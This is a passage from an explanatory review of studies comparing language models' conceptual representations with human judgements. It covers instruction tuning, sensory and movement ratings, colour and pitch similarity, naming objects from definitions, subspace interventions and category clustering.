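The researchers then put all the properties of the models into one regression, which explained 78% of the variation in scores. Instruction tuning was again the strongest predictor and was associated with an R² about 0.13 higher. Wider layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted higher scores. The paper's abstract lists larger attention heads, the components that let a model draw on other words in the text, among the strongest predictors too. Head size correlated with scores on its own (r = 0.30), but it had no significant effect in the full regression.

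Similarly, larger models matched people better (r = 0.45), but the number of weights added nothing significant once the regression included the other properties. Larger models usually have wider layers, so this doesn't mean that a much smaller model would match people equally well. Among instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, though, going from 4 to 27 billion weights raised the score only from 0.44 to 0.46. *Human alignment of neural network representations*, an earlier study of vision models, reports that scale and architecture had essentially no effect on the match with human odd-one-out choices, while training data and the training objective mattered much more.

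Training on images made no difference by itself, and in the regression it was associated with slightly lower scores. That association was barely significant, and the study included few multimodal models. These models also received only names, so visual training could help only by changing their knowledge of words. This may be why the result differs from the advantage Du and colleagues reported for multimodal models. Visual training could also help more with sensory ratings than with similarity.

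Studdiford and colleagues also report that models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. This may be an artefact of category size, because smaller sets of points are easier to fit. The list contains 10 pieces of furniture and 7 containers, but 20 animals and 31 foods.

The main findings held for 213 emotion words, such as "dread", "love" and "rage". Instruction tuning again had a large effect (t = 5.09 in the regression, against 5.73 for objects). Wider layers and longer context were also associated with a better match to human judgements, as they were for objects. Emotions are hard to photograph, so the benefit of instruction tuning is unlikely to depend on comparing names with pictures.

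### Better concepts or better answers?

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings models' representations closer to people's. In the embeddings of tuned models, members of a category were closer together and different categories were further apart. But tuning would have the same effect if it only made models answer the question more reliably. Suppose a model's concepts have the same similarity structure as people's, but it often picks one of the two options more or less at random. Categories will be less distinct in the embedding fitted to its answers, and training the model to answer properly will make them more distinct even if its concepts stay the same.

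The untuned models were likely to answer badly because they had been trained only to continue text, and the prompt gave them a question and the word "Answer:" without any examples. The researchers also used each model's default settings, which normally include some randomness in the choice of words.

Before tuning, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.10 with 7 billion weights and 0.36 with 14 billion, but after tuning the two were almost level. This also suggests that the smaller model was worse at answering the question, because it is hard to believe that its concepts were far less human-like and that instruction tuning then made up nearly all of the difference. This fits the results of Linhardt and colleagues for the smallest Qwen 2.5, whose hidden states matched people far better than its written answers did.

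Studdiford and colleagues also scored FastText's static word vectors, which involve no prompting or answering. FastText's score was notably high, even though it is much smaller than the language models. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that are much weaker on ordinary benchmarks. Since GPT-5.4 can follow an instruction to name one of two objects, the ability to answer cannot explain all the differences in score between models.

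Knowledge from pretraining matters as well. A version of the Instella model from partway through pretraining scored 0.11, and the score rose to 0.24 by the end of pretraining. Later training on example answers, and then on comparisons between better and worse answers, raised it to 0.37.

The correlations with benchmarks also suggest that the ability to follow instructions contributes to the match with people, beyond general ability. The match correlated at 0.74 with BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, and at 0.71 with MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. It correlated at 0.68 with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and at only 0.36 with MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval were only moderately correlated with each other (0.44). From these figures, BIG-Bench Hard alone would account for about 55% of the variation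 in the match with people, and the two together for about 70%.

Two simple experiments could help show what instruction tuning changes. Researchers could give the untuned models a few worked examples before each question, or compare the probabilities they assign to the two options instead of using their written answers. If the untuned models then scored nearly as well as the tuned ones, tuning would mainly have improved how the models answer. If a large gap remained, researchers could also check whether tuning had moved the similarities between hidden states closer to people's.

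## What text alone recovers about the senses and movement

No language model has tasted salt or kicked a ball, and the earlier GPT models had never processed a picture. But GPT models' ratings of how similar two colours or two tones are agree closely with people's. Models' ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and to parts of the body matched people's less well, and the match was weakest for movement. The movement results are hard to interpret because a model can score badly on one question about the body and well on another.

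### Do concepts need sensory experience?

According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand a concept partly by re-enacting their experiences with it. Thinking of a flower would draw on how flowers look, smell and feel. Brain studies give this view some support. Chlapanis and colleagues cite evidence that action words engage brain areas that control movement. That activity could be a side effect of understanding the words, but Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's ability to process action words. This suggests that the area contributes to understanding.

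The best evidence that language can convey sensory knowledge comes from people born blind, who represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. They can learn a flower's shape by touch but not its colour, so they have probably learned about colour mostly from language.

Text-only language models are a more extreme case because they have no senses at all, though the people who wrote their training text had them. If a model learns from text that orange lies between red and yellow, then written language contains that fact. It doesn't follow that people usually learn it from language, or that language would contain it if nobody had ever seen colours. Children also can't be learning in the same way as these models, since a person would need 20,000 years to read what GPT-3 was trained on, according to an estimate cited by Xu and colleagues.

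Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), who ran the experiment on colours and tones, describe such results as a lower bound on the perceptual information in language. If a model succeeds, the information must be in its training data, but it may also be there when a model fails, because the model may not have learned it or the question may not have elicited it.

### Reading size from word vectors

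Even static word vectors contain some information about size, speed and weight. The cosine between two vectors can't isolate this information, because it measures only how related the words are overall. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but differ greatly in how dangerous they are. To measure size separately, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, drew a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" and found where each animal falls along it.

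The direction of the line is the difference between the two vectors:

size = large − small.

Multiplying each of an animal's numbers by the matching number in the size vector and adding the results gives the animal's score. Suppose "large" is (1, 3) and "small" is (−1, 3). Subtracting "small" from "large" gives a size vector of (2, 0). If "horse" is (1, 0) and "mouse" is (−1, 2), the horse scores 2 and the mouse −2. Using "large" alone would give the horse 1 and the mouse 5, which is the wrong order. The mouse scores higher there only because of the second number, which is the same in "large" and "small", so the subtraction removes it.

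Grand and colleagues averaged nine such lines, made by pairing each of three words for one end of the scale with each of three for the other. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, with 25 people rating each. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.47, and it fell to 0.06 when they used only one end of the scale. The correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for how expensive cities are. Disagreement among raters can't explain much of the shortfall, since the median correlation between two halves of the raters was 0.94.

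### Colours and tones described in text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers for each pair. They described colours by hex codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue (pure red is #FF0000), and tones by their frequencies. The table gives a correlation with human data for each sense.

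| | What people compared | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The loudness correlation is less impressive than the others, because a program that subtracted one decibel figure from the other might do as well. The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

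The ratings also reproduced two well-known patterns in perception. People see violet and red as similar even though they are at opposite ends of the spectrum, so colours form a circle when similar ones are placed close together. GPT-4's ratings produced the same colour wheel. For tones, the models' ratings fell as the notes moved further apart in pitch but rose sharply at an octave, where one frequency is twice the other. Plotted in three dimensions, GPT-3's ratings formed a spiral that makes one full turn per octave. The researchers first averaged the ratings of all pairs the same interval apart. This made the spiral more regular but can't have created the peak at the octave.

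A model could rate colours by doing arithmetic on the hex codes. To test this, the researchers replaced the codes with names such as "azure" and "amber", and GPT-4's ratings still had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.53 when they used only words that people associated with each colour. Memorised data can't explain the pitch result, because the human ratings were new. Shifting the frequencies slightly away from standard notes didn't lower GPT-4's score.

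However, the models' training data probably included music theory texts that discuss octaves. GPT-4's explanations of its ratings mentioned the octave for 10 of the 13 pairs in which one frequency was double the other. Some of GPT-4's apparent knowledge of hearing may therefore come from textbooks rather than from how people ordinarily talk about sounds.

GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, but this gave it no special advantage with colour. It improved on the average of the other models by 0.15 for colour, compared with 0.16 for pitch and taste. It scored 0.77 when shown the colours themselves, lower than when given hex codes. That test was harder, though, because the prompt contained no examples and the researchers collected only one answer per pair.

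In the same study, models and people named 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 used both for roughly the right colours. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.59 with English speakers, while two groups of English speakers scored about 0.74 with each other. GPT-4 did worse when the colours were given in a less common notation than hex codes, so some of this knowledge seems tied to how web pages specify colours.

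### Descriptions of whole scenes

Descriptions can also preserve much of how people see whole scenes. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar scenes were close together, and do the same with one-sentence captions. The average similarities from the two tasks correlated at 0.78. The caption arrangements also predicted the brain activity of eight other people looking at the photographs almost as well as the photograph arrangements did. This was true even for participants who had arranged the captions before seeing any photographs.

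These readers had a lifetime of seeing, so they could imagine the scenes. The result shows that a caption is enough for someone with visual experience, but not that text could replace that experience. The choice of photographs also favoured a match, because they came from a set selected to cover as wide a range of caption meanings as possible. Captions would probably work less well for distinguishing 100 photographs of kitchens.

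### Ratings for the senses and the body

Xu and colleagues gave models single words and asked, for example, how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso. They compared the answers with two sets of human ratings for about 4,442 words. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated properties such as valence (how good or bad something is) and arousal (how exciting it is). In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body.

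The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which learned from text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which also learned from images. The table shows rank correlations with the average human ratings. Some come from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
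| Dominance (feeling in control) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability (how easy it is to picture) | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the earlier version, GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for dimensions unrelated to the senses or movement and 0.57 for sensory and movement dimensions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the match is closest for non-sensory properties, weaker for the senses and weakest for movement.

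The results vary by property and model. GPT-4 matched people better on vision and touch (both 0.76) than on arousal or dominance. When the researchers compared whole similarity structures, the two GPT models scored only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on non-sensory properties, but about 0.21 lower on movement. The two Google models scored more than 0.2 lower on both than on non-sensory properties, and their scores on the senses and movement did not differ significantly.

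Raw correlations also depend on how much people agree. Xu and colleagues therefore compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. They expressed the shortfall in standard deviations, so a negative figure means that the model agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. Averaging the published figures within each group gives this:

| | Non-sensory | Senses | Movement |
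|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PaLM | 0.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

By this measure, no model did worse on movement than on the senses. The figures also depend on how much agreement varies from pair to pair, so they don't show that models understand movement better than smell. But the low match for movement must be partly due to people disagreeing about things like how much they use their torso to experience a flower.

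The pattern of results barely changed when Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete the words were, or when they used only the words that appear in both sets of norms. The models also did about as well on most of the other published norms the researchers tried, although Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15.

The models got slightly different questions from people. When asked how much they experienced a word, they replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it. The human participants had also seen a picture of the five body parts, which the researchers replaced with a description for the models. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) left out the body-part ratings for this reason.

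### Does training on images help?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions related to vision. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings on each dimension correlated with their ratings for vision. The strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 dimensions, and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The pattern weakened or disappeared when they replaced vision with less visual dimensions.

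This fits the idea that learning from images makes a model's ratings more human-like. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and GPT-3.5's ratings agreed unusually poorly with human ratings on vision and imageability, which left the most room for improvement there.

More recent comparisons suggest that models can match people's sensory ratings well without images, and that processing images doesn't guarantee a good match. When Chlapanis and colleagues had models rate 751 nouns, the text-only model Qwen3, with 8 billion weights, had an average correlation of 0.81 with people on sensory dimensions such as colour, sound and touch. Its counterpart Qwen3-VL, which also processes images, reached only 0.30. The two may differ in other parts of their training, so the gap doesn't show that images do harm. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, another text-only model, performed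 comparably to GPT-4.

### Newer models and other kinds of words

By 2026, the best models had closed much of the gap in sensory ratings but not the gap in movement ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues measured movement with a single item, "self-motion".

| | Sensory dimensions | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
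| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the smallest Gemma on "self-motion", probably because its ratings reflect a different meaning of the term from the one the human raters used, rather than because it encodes less about movement. The term could refer to things that move by themselves or to a person's own movements.

When people listed properties of abstract words such as "justice", 32.5% of the properties concerned emotions and other inner states, compared with 13.5% for GPT-5.4 and 7.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the concept made their lists match people's less closely. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34, still far below the human ceiling of 0.97.

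Instruction tuning may contribute to this gap. Qwen3 scored 0.45 on the same prompt before tuning and 0.36 after, and a small Gemma model showed a similar drop. On triplets, by contrast, tuned models matched people better. However, the untuned models needed worked examples to do the task, and those examples influenced what they listed.

Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, tested four models on 695 words that children learn early. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.82 for concreteness, imageability and how easily the human body can interact with a thing. The last result is surprising if models lack knowledge of the body. They did poorly on how much people experience a word through the head or torso. They also did poorly on arousal, which isn't about the senses or movement, with correlations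 below 0.45.

The models matched people least well on function words such as "of" and "because". People rated "in" as more concrete than "of", presumably because people can see one thing inside another, but the models gave all such words low concreteness ratings.

### How the colour and movement results fit together

The colour and movement experiments differ in what the models were given and asked, as well as in the sense involved. Marjieh and colleagues gave the models a precise description of each stimulus and asked how similar two stimuli were. Xu and colleagues gave only a word and asked how strongly people experience it in a certain way. Even within vision, GPT-3.5 did well on colour similarity, with a correlation above 0.6, but reached only 0.27 when rating how much words relate to vision.

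Rating colours requires information about how they relate to each other, which people have written a great deal about. Rating a flower for vision requires estimating how much seeing matters to people's experience of flowers and expressing that as a number on a scale. A model could encode how colours relate and still use that scale very differently from people.

People also describe movement less often. They rarely write that they lean forward to get out of a chair, just as participants in the norming studies rarely wrote that a turtle has a head. Xu and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the low match; their other is that concepts of movement depend more on bodily experience than concepts such as colour do. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because a model trained on text would do badly under either. For a fairer comparison with the colour experiment, researchers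 could describe pairs of movements in detail and ask the model how similar they are.

### Missing knowledge or a poor way of asking?

A model's ratings sometimes match people's much better when the question is more specific. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience words through the hand and arm correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings. On a separate set of norms for how easily things can be grasped, the correlation was 0.88. The two sets contain different words, so the comparison isn't exact, but GPT-4 could hardly have reached 0.88 with little information about hands.

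Chlapanis and colleagues also found evidence inside two Gemma 3 models, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors down into many components, most of them inactive at any one time. For most dimensions, the best component correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, and some tracked people's ratings better than the model's own answers did. Picking the best of many components inflates these figures somewhat, but with 751 words, chance is unlikely to produce correlations this high. So the models contained information related to the senses that they did not fully use in their ratings.

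Further training can have a large effect too. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Before fine-tuning, its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though it can process images. Afterwards, it scored above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 sensory and movement dimensions. For the word "shouter", the original model gave fairly similar ratings across the dimensions, while the fine-tuned one gave high ratings for hearing and the mouth.

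GPT-4o-mini must already have encoded the fact that people shout with their mouths before fine-tuning, because ratings of other words could hardly have taught it this. Those ratings could have taught it how people use the scale. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's semantic space, but their evidence is the ratings it gave, which would also change if the model had only learned to answer differently.

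A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved at rating movement in English, though it had seen no movement ratings. Part of that gain may come from links between the senses and movement, such as the link between touch and the hands. But training on the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format helped much less. For touch, it raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on English ratings. The training carried over only partly from one format to another, much as GPT-3's yes/no answers about tools and reptiles did not carry over to its similarity ratings.

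Hagihara and Miyazawa gave their models between 10% and 50% of the human ratings as a guide and found no clear improvement on the remaining words. That many examples should have helped if the models had merely misunderstood the scale. Models may, however, need training, and not only examples, to change how they rate words. But some of the knowledge may be missing for properties such as the role of the torso, where neither text nor people's own ratings offer a clear pattern.

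## Concepts inferred from descriptions

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a word and asked something about it. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, a 2025 study, Ningyu Xu (not the Xu behind the sensory ratings), Qi Zhang and colleagues instead gave the model a description and had it name the thing described. They took a vector from inside the model just before it answered. The similarities among these vectors hardly depended on which examples were in the prompt, and they predicted human judgements better than static word vectors did. The researchers conclude that language models organise concepts in a way that doesn't depend on context. However, they changed the examples but not the task, and results from 2026 are mixed on whether the structure would survive a change of task.

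### One prompt, step by step

Each prompt contains some descriptions followed by an arrow and the right word, and then one description without its word. With two examples, it could look like this:

> dried grape ⇒ raisin
>
> a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele
>
> a small very thin pancake ⇒

The model continues the text, and its answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the intended word or a listed synonym. The model gets no instructions, so it has to infer the task from the examples.

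The main model was LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights and no instruction tuning. The researchers used its hidden state at the last arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the representation of the concept. At that point the model has processed the whole description but hasn't yet written "crepe", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat", because a description normally fits only one meaning.

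The descriptions were the definitions of the 1,854 THINGS objects. In each of five runs, the researchers drew the examples from a random fifth of the objects and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy rose from 79.5% with one example to 89.5% with 24, and further examples made little difference.

LLaMA3-70B may have seen some of these definitions in training, but it also named 83% of the objects from definitions that GPT-3.5 had reworded. On 21,402 words from WordNet, including verbs and abstract words, it scored 72%. It still scored 78% when the researchers shuffled all the words in each THINGS definition, so much of the task can be done without grammar.

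The researchers also tried to mislead the model by giving it an example that paired the description it had to name with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other objects, it switched to the correct word, so it wasn't just copying the label from a matching line in the prompt. The smaller LLaMA3-8B was much easier to mislead.

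### How the similarity structure settles

For each set of examples, Ningyu Xu and colleagues calculated how similar every pair of objects was in the model's vectors, then correlated these similarities with those from a prompt with 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. It followed the model's accuracy at naming objects almost perfectly.

They repeated the experiment with 66 other open models. Models that named more than 70% of the objects had similar structures, while those that named fewer than half differed more from each other. The closer a model's structure was to LLaMA3-70B's, the better the model did on benchmarks of understanding and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83). Many of the 66 were unfinished versions saved during training, though, and almost anything that improves with training would correlate with benchmark scores in such a mixed group.

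### Predicting human judgements

The table compares LLaMA3-70B's vectors with those of FastText and DeConf. DeConf is a set of static vectors that uses information from WordNet and has a separate vector for each meaning of a word.

| Human data | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | DeConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings of 999 word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices (accuracy) | 52% | 43% | 50% |
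| Sorting objects into 23 categories (accuracy) | 91% | 78% | 85% |

The word pairs come from SimLex-999, a set of ratings that separates similarity from association. Coffee and a cup, for example, are associated but not similar. LLaMA3-70B had an advantage only on similarity. On another set, in which people rated how related words are, it tied with FastText at about 0.75.

On the odd-one-out choices, LLaMA3-70B's accuracy was a little over halfway between chance and the estimated ceiling of 68%. To test categorization, the researchers assigned each object to the category whose average vector, calculated without that object, was nearest, as in prototype theory. Comparing the object with individual members instead, as in exemplar theory, gave 87% accuracy.

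These comparisons favour LLaMA3-70B because it was given definitions, while FastText had only the words being defined. The definition of "ukulele", "a small guitar having four strings", makes it almost explicit that a ukulele is a musical instrument. DeConf, which uses information from WordNet, came much closer to LLaMA3-70B on categories and odd-one-out choices. A fairer comparison would give the static vectors the same definitions, for instance by averaging the vectors of the words in each one. That average might do quite well, since LLaMA3-70B could name most objects from scrambled definitions.

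The last test used the 52 category-property pairs from the earlier work on size and danger, where static vectors had a median correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings. LLaMA3-70B's median was 0.82, and its correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 pairs. Its weakest result was for the age associated with items of clothing.

This test used a different prompt, however. For animal size, it gave the ratings of the two extremes, a whale and an ant, and then asked for a rating of each animal. As in the earlier work, the researchers scored the animals along a line, here from the ant's vector to the whale's. Leaving out the two extremes lowered the median only to 0.80. But if the model is about to give a rating when the vector is taken, the line may just run from low ratings to high ones. The result shows that LLaMA3-70B can rate animals by size, but not that the vector it uses to name a whale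 also contains the whale's size.

### Colour, texture and brain activity

LLaMA3-70B failed most often on odd-one-out choices where people had relied on how things look. The seven dimensions with the highest failure rates were all colours, including yellow, green and black, followed by texture and shape. Ningyu Xu and colleagues suggest that text may be an inefficient source of such information, or may lack it entirely.

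GPT-4's human-like colour ratings make the second possibility unlikely for colour in general. A simpler explanation is again that people saw photographs, which showed details missing from the definitions, such as the yellow of a particular car. For things with a typical colour, such as bananas, the model could have learned the colour without including it in the vector used to produce the name.

The vectors also predicted brain activity in three people who looked at pictures of 720 of the objects. The researchers fitted a regression for each small volume of the brain and tested it on held-out objects. The predictions worked across much of the visual cortex, including areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, and FastText added little. But in early visual areas, the 66-dimensional embedding of human choices explained variation that LLaMA3-70B's vectors did not, which fits the weak results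 for colour and texture. Broad categories could account for much of the match in the higher areas, as with the brain results for multimodal models.

### Why convergence might show a stable organisation

Suresh and colleagues doubt that words have any stable meaning in a transformer. Ningyu Xu and colleagues answer that the relations among the vectors can stay the same even when the vectors change. These relations are central to conceptual role semantics, the philosophical view that a concept's meaning depends on how it relates to other concepts and its role in thought, not on a link to the world. If crepes remain close to pancakes and far from ukuleles whatever examples the prompt contains, the model represents something more general than the particular prompt.

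A correlation of 0.97 rules out the most extreme worry, that each new prompt reorganises the model's concepts from scratch. But much of the prompt stayed the same every time, including the task, the arrow and the description of the crepe. Similar descriptions would tend to produce similar vectors under any set of examples, so some agreement was likely anyway. The researchers tested accuracy with reworded definitions, but they don't report whether the similarity structure also stayed the same.

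The rise from 0.80 to 0.97 could also occur simply because more examples make the task clearer. One example may not show whether the answer should be a name, a category or a longer phrase, but 24 do. The structure would then settle as the task became clear, which would also explain why it followed accuracy so closely. If the examples called for ratings or features instead, the structure could be different but just as stable.

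GPT-3's answers about tools and reptiles disagreed across tasks. We can't infer from stability across examples of one task whether a newer model's answers would also disagree across tasks. Ningyu Xu and colleagues had vectors from a naming task and a rating task, but they don't report comparing the structures of the two sets. They also acknowledge that models may not use these representations when generating ordinary text.

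### Changing the vectors to change the answer

A follow-up by the same group provides evidence, which the similarity studies lacked, that the structure affects what the model writes. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the naming task to Llama-3.1-70B. From about the middle layer onwards, the objects' vectors varied along much the same directions from one layer to the next. The researchers picked out 1,180 of these directions, in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and called them a conceptual subspace.

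They then replaced the description at the end of a prompt with a different one, so that the model would no longer give the original answer. While the model processed the altered prompt, they replaced the part of its hidden state that lay in the subspace with the corresponding part from the original prompt. At the best layer, this restored 98% of the lost log-probability of the original answer. Removing the subspace from a layer made the right word less likely, but the model often still produced it, so it must have other ways to reach the answer.

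Random subspaces of the same size had far less effect, but this was a weak test. The researchers had chosen the 1,180 directions because the objects differ along them, whereas a random set would contain only about a seventh of the differences. A better test moved a difference between two objects from one set of examples to another. For example, we can subtract the vector for "raisin" from the vector for "crepe" under one set of examples, rotate the result to fit a second set, and add it to "raisin" there. In such tests, the model shifted strongly towards the other word, almost as much as when the difference came from the same set of examples. The researchers had fitted the rotation on other objects, so the relation between the two objects did carry over to the second set.

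This is good evidence for the representational claim within the naming task, at least for large models, but in Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual one. The researchers found similar patterns when models gave antonyms, capitals, the countries of landmarks and the states of national parks. But they analysed each task separately and with different items, so we can't tell from these results whether a concept keeps the same relations across tasks.

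### Changing more than the examples

Middle and late layers, where the follow-up found its stable subspace, can also reorganise with context. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), these layers of a Gemma 2 model came to reflect the layout of a grid as the model received more text about it, while an early layer stayed the same. A structure can therefore be stable because the model rebuilds it in much the same way each time, rather than because it is permanently there.

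Hu and colleagues, who varied the prompt more than Ningyu Xu's group did, also found a pattern in how the words' vectors move. To predict how "hammer" would move in Llama 3.1, they checked which words moved like it in Qwen 2.5 and took a weighted average of those words' movements in Llama. This worked clearly better than the same procedure with shuffled weights, but it shows agreement between the models rather than consistency within either one. Words with many close neighbours in meaning also tended to move less.

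The format of a prompt may have a simpler effect. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as comforting and tormenting, in several formats. Ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the change in the vectors between formats, which the researchers attribute mostly to the style of the text. The vectors for some pairs, including physical violence and safety, barely changed. The ten-direction result is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that no single direction explained more than about 15% of the change, since ten directions can together explain most of it. The result also gives some hope that researchers could separate the effect of format from the relations among concepts.

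The most direct support comes from *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), which compared the vectors for 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, size and arithmetic. After rotation and scaling, the average mismatch between tasks was 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled. The model used largely different directions for different tasks, but the numbers kept nearly the same relations to one another, as expected if their organisation is independent of context.

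However, the order of nine numbers is much easier to preserve than the relations among 1,854 objects, which people can compare in many ways. The researchers also excluded the tasks on odd and even numbers and primes from their analysis of shared structure, because those tasks had a different structure. That exclusion matters because 3 is close to 4 in size but groups with 9 as an odd number. Likewise, a hammer and a cobra can be very different kinds of thing but similar in how dangerous they are.

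Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, also found stable representations, but these mostly did not drive the answers. They studied seven relations, such as antonym and synonym, in open-ended questions in two languages and in multiple-choice questions. They identified the attention heads that most influenced the answers and, separately, those that represented a relation most consistently across formats. In four models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the five most influential heads never included any of the five most consistent ones. The influential heads produced almost unrelated vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

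The stable vectors could still affect the answers. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt ending in "salty" that mixed antonyms with translations into French. Without intervention, the model favoured the French word. Adding the stable vector for "antonym" raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points if the vector came from open-ended English questions, and by 35 if it came from multiple-choice ones. The influential vector from open-ended questions raised it by 56 points, but the one from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model write an opening bracket, as in a multiple-choice answer.

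A model could therefore organise concepts in a stable way and still give answers that disagree across tasks, because the parts that produce the answers depend on the format. This might explain GPT-3's ratings of tools and reptiles. However, Opiełka and colleagues studied relations between words, and the same division between stable and format-dependent parts may not exist for objects such as hammers.

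## Categories and typical members inside the models' vectors

When LLaMA3-70B is about to name an object from a description, its vectors sort well into human categories. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (*From Tokens to Thoughts*, 2025) examined the vectors for words themselves in more than 40 models and found moderately human-like categories, but little sign in the vectors that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They concluded that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. A replication supports the findings on categories and typicality, but the conclusion about compression comes from a comparison that heavily favoured the models.

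### Sorting words into categories

The human data came from three classic studies, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). People had judged how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories, such as furniture and fruit. For each item, Shani and colleagues took the input vector, which a model looks up before any processing, and the hidden state at each layer when the model processed a sentence like "This is a robin."

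The researchers grouped the vectors with k-means, setting the number of clusters to the number of human categories. The algorithm puts each item in the cluster with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing.

To compare the clusters with the categories, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about its human category. Even random clusters reveal a little, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance. As Bolik, Stöpler and Artur Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write it,

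AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

E is the average of I over random groupings with the same cluster sizes. H is the number of bits needed to identify an item's group, for whichever grouping needs more.

If a model pairs a robin with a sparrow and a hammer with a saw, I and H are both 1 bit. Only one of the three ways to pair these four items matches the human categories, so E is 1/3 bit and AMI is 1. If the model pairs the robin with the hammer and the sparrow with the saw, I is 0 and AMI is −0.5. The average AMI of random groupings is 0.

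AMI was about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The static vectors of Word2Vec and GloVe scored nearly as high as the best layers of much newer models, so categories this human-like don't require a modern language model.

Bolik and colleagues repeated the test on eight models from the Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 families, with a slightly different clustering algorithm. Their best layers scored between 0.30 and 0.49, somewhat lower than in the original test but still well above chance. The results for input vectors are less consistent. Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45, but their detailed table has no value above 0.29, and Bolik and colleagues got only 0.06 to 0.12. The 0.45 is probably much too high for the newer models.

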